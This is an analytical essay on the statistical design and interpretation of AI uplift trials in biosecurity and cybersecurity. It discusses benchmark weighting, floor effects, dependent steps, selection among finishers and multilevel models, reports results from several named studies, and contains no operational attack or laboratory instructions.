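AI helps under all three weightings, but the ratio ranges from 1.7 to 4.3 on identical data. Weighting benchmarks equally gives the single Long-Form Virology exercise as much influence as 60 virology questions. Its scores are high in both arms, so it raises both averages and lowers the ratio. Weighting tasks equally makes that exercise almost irrelevant, but then the Virology Capabilities Test counts three times as much as World Class Biology only because the study used three times as many of its questions. The right weights depend on what the average is meant to estimate. Weighting tasks equally is reasonable for estimating how much AI helps with a typical virology question. Weighting benchmarks equally makes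 more sense if each one stands for a different skill that an attacker would need, and somebody who thinks one skill matters more could give it more weight.

Zhang and colleagues do not specify the statistical model behind the 4.16 and say only that the accuracies come from "adjusting for variability". The statistical methods they describe in detail are for a separate analysis of the participants' written comments, in which they gave every benchmark equal weight. If they applied that procedure as described, it can't have produced the 4.16, because it kept only questions with at least ten responses from at least five people, and most questions had two participants.

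The 5% baseline cannot be a plain average of the eight benchmark scores, because the three known scores without AI (5.1%, 10.4% and 58.2%) would bring that average to at least 9% even if the other five were zero. A multilevel model could explain the lower number. Such models often report the chance of success for a typical person on a typical question, which is lower than the overall success rate when most questions are hard. Even if this guess is right, the model may not have let the benefit of AI vary between benchmarks, which affects how wide the interval should be.

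Which task is most unusual depends on the measure. Zhang and colleagues single out the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test as the most extreme case, with a score about four times as high with AI. Its gain is larger in percentage points (31, compared with 23 on the Virology Capabilities Test), but the Virology Capabilities Test has the larger gain as a ratio (5.4). An analyst looking for outliers should therefore use the same measure for the check as for the main result.

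### The exercise that went the other way

On seven of the eight benchmarks, people with AI did significantly better. The exception was Long-Form Virology, a single six-part exercise of up to 13 hours. The AI group scored 0.534 on it and the internet group scored 0.582, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scale AI, which ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, writes that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks, but Long-Form Virology was the longest task and showed no advantage for AI.

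The instructions for participants in this exercise left out a section that three of the ten grading criteria for the last part depended on, so the researchers graded that part on the other seven. This makes the human scores harder to compare with those of the models working alone, but it can't easily explain the gap between the arms, because both had the same incomplete instructions.

The other, more important oddity is that everybody received the key research paper at the start and had two hours to study it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this turned the exercise from finding literature into interpreting a paper, and so removed much of what AI could contribute. This is plausible, but they proposed the hypothesis after seeing the result. If it were right, the arms should also have been about equal throughout, but the internet arm did better on three parts, the AI arm did better on one,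 and the two tied on the first. This pattern may be luck, since there were only 15 people and each worked through all the parts. Some people in the AI arm may also have relied on the models when they would have done better to read the paper. A follow-up could test the hypothesis by giving the paper to a random half of each arm.

Both arms had the supplied paper, so the comparison is fair and the paper is not a good reason to delete the exercise. But the exercise measures only how much AI helps somebody who already has the main source, as some attackers would. It makes sense to report the exercise separately and to show the overall result with and without it.

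There is a better reason to exclude Humanity's Last Exam, where AI did help. A few participants found its questions posted in full online, which is a defect in the test whichever arm benefits. The researchers therefore ended data collection early, and the study lists only one person per question. If that figure covers both arms, each question was answered only with AI or only without it, so differences in difficulty between questions could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

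### Large gains and a double zero

ABC-Bench consists of three coding tasks, and its average hides large differences between them. On Fragment, people scored 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without, the largest gap in the study. The AI arm also did significantly better on Robot. On Evasion, everyone in both arms scored zero. That result gives little evidence about whether AI helps, but it enters the average as zero uplift and reduces the benchmark's overall gain. Scale AI counts the three tasks separately, which brings the study's total to ten. By that count, AI helped on eight tasks, made no difference on one, and the AI arm did slightly worse on one.

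The Fragment result is large but uncertain. The two scores exactly match seven successes in nine attempts with AI and one in six without, which would also add up to the 15 people per task. If those were the counts, the p-value is about 0.04, and one more failure in the AI arm would raise it to about 0.12. Fragment should stay in the average, but a headline conclusion that depended on it would be fragile.

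If any one benchmark is left out, AI still helps on at least six of the remaining seven, so no single benchmark can explain why the average effect is positive. The size of the effect could still depend largely on one benchmark, because a count of gains doesn't measure how large they are. In the invented set of 0, 2, 3, 5 and 40 points, four of the five tasks show a gain, but one supplies most of the average. The stronger evidence about size is that the Virology and Human Pathogen tests, which have 100 questions between them, show gains of 23 and 31 points, so removing either would still leave one large gain.

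These two tests and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test share a format. People had to select every correct statement from a list, and the main score gave no credit for a partly correct selection. The three tests contain 140 of the 210 questions. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates ratios. If a question has five statements and somebody judges each one correctly 55% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.55⁵ ≈ 5%. At 77% per statement, the chance is 0.77⁵ ≈ 27%. Judging statements 1.4 times as accurately therefore makes a person more than five times as likely to answer the question correctly. These two percentages are close to the actual scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. The AI arm also did better on a measure that gave partial credit, so the format does not create the uplift, but it may account for much of the ratio's size.

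The comparisons with experts and with models alone need similar care. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had at least an hour and a half. On Long-Form Virology, novices with AI also outscored the average of four models working alone. Two of those models refused most or all of the prompts, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as zero, so the average reflects refusals more than what the other two models could do.

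### Many questions, few people

The study's weakness is its small number of participants. By the approximate count in the first table, ten people supplied 394 of the 454 attempts, or 87%. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had the opposite weakness, with 153 people but only five tasks. Some people benefit more from AI than others, and ten participants are too few for these differences to average out well. If the uplift has a standard deviation of 10 points between people, sampling only ten of them contributes a standard error of about 3.2 points. With so small a sample, this gives a margin of about 7 points either side of the estimate, which thousands of extra questions would not reduce. Gains of 23 and 31 points would still be larger than this margin.

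A larger concern is whether these ten resemble the novices safety researchers worry about. Most of those who did the written tasks were in-person staff on hourly pay. Some participants in the study had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, and may have got more out of the models than an ordinary novice would. Zhang and colleagues argue that hourly pay without bonuses gave people little reason to cheat. But it also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no AI, which could widen the gap between results with and without AI.

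The same ten people produced six of the seven gains, so those six gains are not independent evidence. An unusual group of participants could raise the results on all six benchmarks, and leaving out one benchmark at a time would not reveal it. Leaving out each person in turn would show whether the results depend heavily on one skilled user, but not whether all ten are unusual. The 47 people in the randomly assigned group provide a partial check. In the four exercises they attempted, AI helped on Fragment and Robot, nobody scored on Evasion, and the internet arm did slightly better on Long-Form Virology.

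## Tasks that almost nobody completes, and steps that depend on one another

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, both arms scored zero on Evasion, one of the coding tasks. Those scores could hide a considerable benefit from AI. This loss of information is called a floor effect when almost nobody succeeds in either arm, and a ceiling effect when almost everybody succeeds in both.

Floor effects, which occur when almost nobody completes a task, hide uplift because the success rate doesn't reflect improvement among people who still fail. Suppose skill at a task follows a normal distribution and AI access raises everyone's skill by 0.3 standard deviations. If the pass mark is at the average skill of the internet arm, the success rate rises from 50% to 62%, and a study needs about 275 people per arm for 80% power. If the pass mark is 2.5 standard deviations above that average, the success rate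 rises from 0.6% to 1.4%, and the study needs about 2,600 people per arm. With only 75 people per arm, it would probably record zero or one success in each.

Even if none of 75 people complete a task, the true success rate could still be almost 4% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of people).

A low success rate in the control arm can also be an advantage. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the report on the Los Alamos pilot, recommends tasks that very few people can complete without AI, because a task that most people complete anyway leaves little room for uplift. Such tasks work well if AI gets a sizeable share of novices through them, since a gain of ten percentage points is easier to detect from a low start. Detecting a rise from 2% to 12% takes about 100 people per arm, while a rise from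 45% to 55% takes nearly 400. But they work badly if AI multiplies a tiny chance of success by a modest factor, because a gain by a fixed ratio is harder to detect from a low start, as with the fivefold improvement discussed earlier. Researchers seldom know beforehand which kind of gain they will find.

### How steps multiply

Studies often find success rates near zero because they count only the people who complete every step of a long procedure. Suppose a procedure has three steps with success rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, each among people who have completed the steps before it. The share who finish is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%. If AI raises each rate by a fifth, the share becomes 0.6 × 0.48 × 0.36 ≈ 0.104, or 10.4%. The risk ratio is 1.2 for each step and 1.2³ ≈ 1.73 for the whole procedure. But completion is so rare that a study needs a little over 600 people per arm to detect the change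 with 80% power.

Other ways of scoring the same three steps need fewer people:

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing all three steps | 6% | 10.4% | 615 |
| Completing the first step | 50% | 60% | 385 |
| Average number of steps completed, stopping at the first failure | 0.76 | 0.99 | 265 |
| Average number of steps completed, if everyone attempts all three | 1.20 | 1.44 | 195 |

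The last row assumes that success on one step is independent of success on the others, and that people who fail a step can still attempt the next. Under these assumptions, a study that scores each step needs about a third as many people as one that counts only full completion, because every participant provides information about every step.

A single hard step also affects the result more in a chain than in an average. A task on which nobody succeeds lowers the overall uplift in an average of five tasks by at most a fifth of what it could have been, but in a chain it reduces completion to zero. If the last step's success rate is 0.01 instead of 0.3, only 0.2% of people finish. If AI doubled the success rates of the first two of the three steps, completion would still be only 0.8%, and a trial with 75 people per arm would have no completions in either arm nearly half the time. Conversely,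 AI that helped only with the last step, raising its success rate from 0.01 to 0.3, would multiply completion by thirty.

### Nine completions among 153 people

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had a chain of this kind as its main outcome. The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification, and participants had to complete the middle three to count as a success. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions, with as many attempts as they liked. They received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it.

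Participants could not start some tasks until they had completed others. Everyone had to reach a minimum standard in micropipetting, or spend ten days trying, before moving on. Only those who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. RNA quantification did not open until session 23. Participants could otherwise work on several tasks in parallel, but those who were slow at the early tasks had less time for the rest.

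Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised its total to six of 77 (7.8%) and the risk ratio to 1.18, which would have reversed the direction of the estimate. One more would have produced a near tie. Neither change would have made the result significant. The internet arm had five completions, so the AI arm would have needed 13 to pass the one-sided test that the researchers used. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges in its account that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

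The researchers had expected far more completions. The next table compares the success rates in their power calculation with what happened.

| Outcome | Planned, internet | Planned, AI | Observed, internet | Observed, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

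The plan implied about 14 completions in the internet arm and 31 in the AI arm. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast lower rates of 12% and 27%, or about 9 and 21 completions. Cell culture in the internet arm succeeded at roughly the planned rate, although Hong and colleagues describe the rate as much higher than anticipated. The shortfall came from cloning and virus production, where the internet arm's success rates were less than a third of those planned.

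Cloning was also the task on which the planners expected AI to help most, by 27 percentage points, but it was the only one of the five on which the AI arm did worse. In the participants' transcripts, the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and reagents, which may explain the result.

How badly the forecast failed depends on the measure. The observed risk difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, which rules out both the planned gain of 21.6 points and the forecast gain of 15. As ratios, the plan and the forecast multiply the completion rate by 2.15 and 2.25, and both are inside the ratio's interval, which extends to 2.62. If the true rate in the internet arm were 4%, multiplying it by 2.25 would add only five points, which is within the interval for the difference. Active Site concludes that the models probably did not have a large effect. The results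 support this well for how many more novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks, but poorly for how many times their chances increased.

Hong and colleagues also calculated the trial's power after the fact, using the internet arm's observed success rate of 6.6%. The trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2.0 and 73% to detect one of 3.0, which correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% in the AI arm. If AI had tripled the odds of completion, the trial would have missed the effect about one time in four. Analysts often insert the observed effect into power calculations made after a trial, which only restates the p-value. This calculation is more useful because it combines an observed baseline with hypothetical effects, but the baseline comes from just five successes and its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 14%.

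### Successes that fall on the same people

Active Site explains the low completion rate by saying that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. This is true only if each chance is measured among people who have already completed the earlier tasks, as in the invented chain above. Multiplying the trial's overall success rates gives about 1.2% for the internet arm and 2.0% for the AI arm, or roughly one person in each, but five people in the internet arm and four in the AI arm completed all three tasks.

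Successes tend to cluster because some people are more able or more persistent than others, and because only those who succeeded at cell culture could go on to virus production. The researchers had expected some clustering. Their planned rates for the internet arm multiply to 13%, but they raised this to 18.8% by assuming a correlation between cell culture and virus production.

This clustering explains why the primary outcome slightly favours the internet arm while most of the individual tasks favour AI. In the AI arm, 14 people succeeded at virus production and 12 completed cloning, but only four did both. In the internet arm, nine people succeeded at virus production, and five of them had also completed cloning. The direction of the primary outcome therefore depends on which few people happened to complete both tasks. If the two groups in the AI arm had overlapped as much as possible,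 12 people would have completed both tasks instead of four.

The gates also make it hard to interpret the results for single tasks. In virus production, 18% of people succeeded with AI and 12% without, a risk ratio of 1.54. This comparison of the arms is fair because it counts everyone, including people who never got to attempt the task. But part of the advantage comes from cell culture, since 53 people in the AI arm got through it and could try virus production, compared with 42 in the internet arm. Of those who could try, 26% succeeded in the AI arm and 21% in the internet arm. The ratio of 1.54 is the product of a ratio of 1.25 for cell culture and a ratio of 1.23 for virus production among those who could try it.

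The figure of 1.23 is no longer a comparison of randomised groups. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but the people who pass cell culture with AI may differ from those who pass without it. Hong and colleagues warn that their design can't cleanly separate the effect of AI on one task from the effects of difficulty, timing, prerequisites and participants' choices about what to attempt. For the same reason, the five tasks provide less independent evidence than five separate experiments would.

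A more encouraging result also calls for caution. The researchers divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI arm had the higher completion rate on 21 of 22 (16 of 17 in Active Site's account). This would be overwhelming evidence of a benefit only if the steps were independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has normally passed the first three, so an arm that gets more people started will tend to lead at every later step as well. The 22 comparisons are closer to four results, one for each task, and even those are not independent, because the same people produced all of them.

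### A pilot with a second attempt

The Los Alamos pilot had only ten participants, five per arm, and a single task in three stages, each of which depended on the one before. One arm could use the internet, and the other could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed the whole task. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. Those three more completions halved the apparent uplift, from 40 percentage points to 20.

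*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports one success at first in the internet arm and one more on the second attempt, but gives a final total of three.

If the correct total is two, the gap after both attempts is still 40 points. In a study this small, one person's result changes the estimate by 20 points, and even the larger gap could easily be due to chance. An expert also helped participants who were stuck, so the success rates are for novices with some human guidance.

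In the pilot, participants had to pass each stage to reach the next, so few were left by the third. All five people with AI and four of the five without it passed the first stage. Three of the remaining five with AI and one of the remaining four without it passed the second. Everyone who reached the third stage passed it, but with only three people with AI and one without it, that result provides almost no information about AI's effect.

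The Los Alamos report recommends dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one. This keeps the full randomised groups at every step, as in the last row of the table for the invented chain. But people who are given a good starting point for each segment have an advantage over an attacker who has to produce it, so success on the segments doesn't directly give the rate of completing the whole procedure.

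The report also argues that uplift studies should abandon statistical power and formal tests in favor of detailed description, because people and circumstances vary too much. Detailed observation can show where novices get stuck, but a description of ten people cannot show whether AI raises success by 5 percentage points or by 50. Variation between people also makes it more important to report how uncertain an estimate is.

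### RAND's three attack chains

Almost no one in RAND's cyber trial completed the two harder of its three attack chains, with or without AI, so both chains showed a floor effect. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. The challenges covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours, and those in the AI arm could use the leading chatbots of 2025.

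On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background. The uplift estimates for completing the chains were generally not statistically significant, because the groups were small. If half of the 157 participants were novices, there were about 39 in each arm. With success rates of, say, 30% and 48%, the 95% interval for an 18-point difference would run from about −3 to 39 points.

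Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may help novices more than skilled people, as some studies in other fields have found. They describe the evidence as limited, and it is weaker than the two figures suggest, because the 13-point difference between 18 and 5 has a margin of error of about 30 points either way under the same assumptions. A ceiling effect could also produce this pattern. If most technical participants can finish the easiest chain unaided, AI has little room to raise their success rate, however useful it is to them. The harder chains would have been a better test of whether AI helps skilled people, but almost nobody completed them, so any difference was hidden.

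The models' safeguards may also have lowered the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, by contrast, used models without safety classifiers. Sperisen and colleagues found that AI agents could complete the same challenges a few months later, so the floor effect was also specific to the period of the study.

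### Did AI help people start or help them finish?

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and interpret it as AI giving people basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally with every part of the attack. If so, AI would bring in new attackers without making them much better at the later stages, which would matter for safety.

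However, an equal boost at every step also produces the largest gains at the start, if researchers measure gains in percentage points and count all participants. The table shows this for the invented chain from earlier, giving the share of participants who have completed each step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| AI raises the success rate of every step by a fifth | 60% | 29% | 10% |
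| AI raises only the success rate of the first step by a fifth | 60% | 24% | 7% |

With an equal boost at each step, the gain shrinks from 10 points to about 9 and then 4, only because fewer people are left. If AI helps only at the start, the gain shrinks from 10 points to 4 and then 1. Both patterns would look like onboarding. The ratios would distinguish them, since they grow from step to step with an equal boost but stay at 1.2 if AI helps only at the start. But with about 40 novices per arm, no study could reliably tell 29% from 24%.

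Analyzing the later steps only among people who reached them can be even more misleading. Suppose each arm has 100 novices, 40 strong and 60 weak. Without AI, all the strong novices and none of the weak ones pass the first step, and 20 of those 40 (50%) pass the second. With AI, 40 of the weak novices also pass the first step, and everyone's chance at the second step rises by ten points, from 50% to 60% for strong novices and from 10% to 20% for weak ones. Then 24 + 8 = 32 of the 80 who reach the second step pass it, so the success rate falls from 50% to 40% even though AI improved everyone's chances.

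AI improved every individual's chance at the second step, but the success rate among those who reached it was 40% with AI and 50% without, because AI helped weaker people get past the first step. Of all 100 people in each arm, 32% succeeded with AI and 20% without. This comparison gets the direction right, but it combines the effects of both steps, so it can't show how much AI helped with the second one alone. To measure that, researchers have to let everyone attempt the second step, or randomly assign AI access again when people reach it.

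Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future work focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. This follows from the fact that the success rates of the steps multiply. Testing a bottleneck separately would also solve the selection problem.

### Faster among those who finished

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. AI may also affect who finishes, so those who finished with AI may not be comparable to those who finished without it.

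The resulting error can go in either direction. Suppose a study has 40 people per arm and an eight-hour limit. In the internet arm, ten people finish, each in four hours. In the AI arm, ten similar people also finish in four hours, and AI enables seven others to finish in seven hours. The average time among finishers is 4 hours without AI and 5.2 hours with it. Comparing these averages would suggest that AI slows people down, even though it slowed nobody and helped seven more people finish.

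AI can also appear to speed people up when it only does harm. Suppose ten people in the internet arm finish in three hours and ten in seven, for an average of five hours. The AI arm has a similar group, but bad advice stops the slower ten from finishing, while the faster ten still take three hours. The average among finishers is then three hours, so AI seems to make people about 1.7 times faster.

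In RAND's trial, more novices finished the easiest chain with AI than without it. If the additional finishers were slower than the rest, the figure of 2.2 would understate how much AI speeds up a capable novice. This is plausible, but comparing only finishers can't confirm it. A fairer analysis includes everyone and counts those who didn't finish as having used the full eight hours. In the first example, this gives averages of 7.0 hours without AI and 6.8 with it, correctly showing a small benefit. In their analysis of completion times, Hong and colleagues also included people who never succeeded.

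### An earlier trial at Meta

Steps that depended on one another caused problems in one of the first public cyber uplift trials, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The trial tested Meta's model Llama 3 405B with 62 Meta employees, half experts in offensive security and half novices. Each person spent an hour on one hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both the search engine and the model. Both challenges had four phases, and each phase built on the one before.

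Novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, an increase of 22% (p = 0.34). None of them finished all four phases in either hour, so a count of full completions would have shown no difference between the two hours. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model (p = 0.75). Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

The significance test compared how quickly people completed the phases they had started, so the difference it tested was smaller than 22%. Each of the 31 novices started the first phase, and if they took the phases in order, they started another phase after each one they completed. They would therefore have started 63 phases without the model and 70 with it. They completed 32 phases without the model, about 51% of those started, and 39 with it, about 56%, so the ratio of the completion rates is about 1.10. Novices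 who got further with the model's help reached a harder phase, and their failures there lowered the completion rate with the model.

A larger problem is that the hour with the model always came second. A random half of each group received the two challenges in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between them should balance out. But practice in the first hour could have improved the results with AI, and tiredness or an approaching meeting could have made them worse. Wan and colleagues list practice and time pressure among the possible explanations and accept that they cannot attribute the difference in results between the two hours to the model.

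They also report that novices took 9 minutes and 12 seconds less per phase with the model, counting only people who reached the same phases in both hours. This compares each person with themselves, so it avoids the mismatch between different groups of finishers in RAND's trial. But it leaves out every phase that someone completed only with the model or only without it, and practice could explain some of the time saved.

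### Scoring how far people get

Several studies avoid floor effects by giving credit for partial progress. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a benchmark study of AI-assisted attacks, divided eight scenarios into steps and had 38 novices make 101 attempts at them. Those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. Counting steps detects help that a pass-or-fail score would miss, but it treats all steps as equally important, even though an early step may be trivial and the last one may be what makes the attack work.

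Progress is also an unreliable guide to completion. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further through a procedure may be more likely to finish it eventually, which is reasonable given that their trial stopped after eight weeks. In molecular cloning, however, the AI arm led at every step except the last. More people with AI reached the intermediate milestone (29% against 24%), but fewer completed the task (16% against 18%). These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't show that early progress is worthless, only that a lead in the early steps doesn't guarantee a lead at the end.

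A milestone helps only if it is easier than the task. In virus production, ten people in each arm reached the milestone, while 14 with AI and nine without it succeeded at the task. The milestone was a separate measurement that some people who succeeded at the task did not pass, so it was no better than the final outcome at avoiding a floor effect.

A more recent cyber study used a graded score from the start and found a large effect with only 40 people. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a computer network with permission to find its weaknesses. They matched participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one person from each pair to work with an AI coding agent, Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other person could not use any language model. Everyone spent eight hours on the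 same open-ended task, attacking identical copies of one network. Each valid finding earned one to eight points, depending on its severity.

People with AI averaged 65.95 points and 15.3 findings, compared with 26.75 points and 5.6 findings for people without it. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more findings. The highest score, 158, came from someone without AI, but the overall difference is much too consistent to be luck in who received AI.

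The scoring removed the floor effect, and the matching made good use of a small sample. But the study has only one task. Its 128 distinct findings all come from the same network, and many depend on getting past the same obstacle. All 40 people gained a foothold in the outer part of the network, so that stage had a ceiling effect. The arms differed at the next stage, where 13 of the 20 people with AI made findings on the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it.

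That one obstacle explains nearly all of the difference in how much of the network people covered. People with AI made findings on an average of 5.70 machines or other assets, compared with 2.55 for people without it. Among people who got inside, the averages were almost the same in both arms, at 7.77 and 8.00. If only 15% of the AI arm had got inside, as in the other arm, its overall average would have been about 2.75. The similar averages don't prove that AI was useless after that point, because the people who got inside are a selected group, but they do show that the result depended heavily on one step in one network.

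The total score can also obscure whether someone reached the internal network. Yu and colleagues ran the same AI agent once without a human, and it scored 76 points, more than the average person working with it, but never reached the internal network. The total score is a sensible outcome for a company that wants a list of its weaknesses. Somebody worried about intruders would care more about who got inside, and on that measure the agent alone did worse than most of the people who used it.

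The study gives good evidence that this agent helped people attack this network, but it doesn't show how much the uplift would vary on other networks. If the network had been easier to enter, both arms might have reached the internal machines and the gap between them might have been small, while nobody in either arm might have reached those machines if it had been harder.

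## What multilevel models can and cannot repair

Leaving out one task at a time and scoring partial progress both help to interpret a study with few tasks, but neither combines all the results into one estimate with a realistic margin of error. The usual tool for that is a multilevel model (also called a hierarchical or mixed-effects model), a regression that treats both people and tasks as samples and estimates how much results vary across each. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a framework of this kind for evaluating AI systems, *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues.

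### The terms of the model

For tasks that people either complete or fail, the model is:

logit P(success) = intercept + person ability + task easiness + (average uplift + task-specific uplift) × AI access

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability must be between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so the model can add its terms together. AI access is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for everyone else.

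Suppose the intercept is −1, so a typical person without AI has a 27% chance of completing a typical task. Somebody slightly more able than average (+0.5) attempts a hard task (−1). Without AI, their log-odds are −1 + 0.5 − 1 = −1.5, a chance of 18%. If the average uplift is 0.35 and AI helps more than usual with this task (+0.4), AI access adds 0.35 + 0.4 = 0.75. Their log-odds rise to −0.75, a chance of 32%.

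There is one average uplift, but each person has their own ability and each task has its own easiness and uplift. The model assumes that abilities, easiness and task-specific uplifts each follow a normal distribution around zero, and it estimates the standard deviation of each. The standard deviation of the task-specific uplifts, which we call the spread, is the τ of the earlier formula, now in log-odds.

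The person term is needed because people who do well on one task tend to do well on others. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues produced 765 results from 153 people doing five tasks each, and treating those results as independent would understate the uncertainty. The easiness term matters most when people attempt different tasks, because without it, someone who happened to get hard tasks would look less able.

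Analysts can easily leave out the term that lets uplift vary by task. A model with only ability and easiness is still a multilevel model, and a paper can truthfully report that it treats tasks as a random sample, but the model's interval is about as narrow as if the tasks were fixed. This is because differences in easiness largely cancel out between the arms, and the model assumes that AI raises the log-odds by the same amount on every task, including untested ones.

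Gilbert and colleagues fitted both versions to their antidepressant data. Both allowed some symptoms to be more common than others, but only the second allowed the drugs' effect to vary between symptoms. Adding that term nearly doubled the standard error of the average effect, from 0.027 to 0.052. Discarding about three quarters of the 5,313 patients would increase the simpler model's standard error by the same amount. The earlier variance formula predicts the increase almost exactly. The effects had a variance of 0.034 across the 17 symptom items, and 0.034/17 + 0.027² ≈ 0.0027, whose square root is 0.052.

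### Partial pooling

A multilevel model also adjusts the estimate for each task, pulling it towards the average of all tasks. This is called partial pooling, and the pull is stronger when the task's own data are weak. Percentage points make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose AI appears to raise success on one task by 30 points with a standard error of 12, while the average uplift is 10 points and the spread is 8. The weight on the task's own result is

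spread² / (spread² + standard error²) = 64 / (64 + 144) ≈ 0.31

and the adjusted estimate is 10 + 0.31 × (30 − 10) ≈ 16 points.

The adjustment is large because the result is more likely to be partly luck than wholly real. With a spread of 8, a true uplift of 30 points would be 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which is rare, while errors of 12 points or more are common. If more people had attempted the task and the standard error were 4, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 26. The spread matters just as much. With the original standard error, a spread of 30 would give an estimate of 27, and a spread of zero would give 10, the same as for every other task.

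Across many tasks, the adjusted estimates are usually closer to the truth than the raw ones, but they can mislead someone who is worried about one particular task. If AI provides 30 points of uplift on that task, the adjusted estimate will be too low, and an attack might depend on that step. Assuming a normal distribution makes this worse, because it treats very unusual tasks as almost impossible. A safety study should therefore report both the raw and the adjusted estimates.

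Pooling can also produce an estimate for a task that provided almost no information. For Evasion, the coding task where everyone in both arms scored zero, a multilevel model would estimate an uplift close to the average of the other tasks, with a wide interval. A reader who looked only at the point estimate might conclude that the study found that AI helped on Evasion.

### Predicting the effect on a new task

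The interval for the average uplift answers a question about the whole task population. Somebody who wants to know how much AI would help with one untested task needs a prediction interval, which also allows for differences between tasks. Gilbert and colleagues use a standard formula from meta-analysis:

average ± 1.96 × √(spread² + standard error²)

Suppose the average uplift is 0.35 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.3, and uplift varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 2.55. The interval for a new task is wider, from 0.45 to 4.45, because it includes both the uncertainty in the average and the variation between tasks (√(0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.583). AI could therefore more than halve the odds of success on a new task or more than quadruple them. The chance that AI lowers the odds is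 about 27% for a new task, compared with 12% for the average over all tasks.

Even with unlimited people and tasks, which would reduce the standard error to zero, the prediction interval would still run from 0.53 to 3.78, because AI really helps more with some tasks than with others. The interval from 0.45 to 4.45 is also too narrow if the spread is estimated from only a handful of tasks. With five tasks, replacing 1.96 with 2.78 from the t-distribution, as the earlier example with unlimited participants did, widens it to between 0.28 and 7.2.

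In the antidepressant trials, the prediction interval is much wider than the interval for the average effect, even though the dataset is very large. The average effect was −0.20 (negative numbers mean fewer or milder symptoms), with a 95% interval from about −0.31 to −0.10. Gilbert and colleagues calculated a prediction interval from −0.58 to 0.17 for a symptom that wasn't on the scale. The drugs clearly help on average, but the formula implies a chance of about one in seven that they would make such a symptom worse.

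Analysts can narrow a prediction interval by finding out why effects differ. When Gilbert and colleagues added a term for whether an item was one of the six core symptoms, the term explained half of the variance between items. A prediction for a new symptom, such as a sleep problem, can then take into account that it is not a core symptom. An uplift study could do the same with a feature such as whether a task needs manual skill, but it would need several tasks of each kind.

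### When people benefit by different amounts

In the equation above, uplift varies between tasks, but everyone gets the same uplift on a given task. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) tests a related model, proposed by Stoetzer and colleagues, on simulated data with a true average effect of 2. The model recovered that average when the effect was the same for everyone. When the effect varied between people, with the same average and a standard deviation of 1, the estimates were substantially biased. We can't infer from one simulated case how large the bias would be in an uplift trial, but it shows that a multilevel model can give a wrong average as well as a wrong margin of error.

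People seem to differ a great deal in how much they gain from AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Because each person worked both alone and with AI, the statistical model could estimate separately how well they did in each condition. Average accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. Across people, the gain had a standard deviation of about 1.5 on the log-odds scale. Differences in gain between people are much harder to measure in a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, where nobody worked under both conditions.

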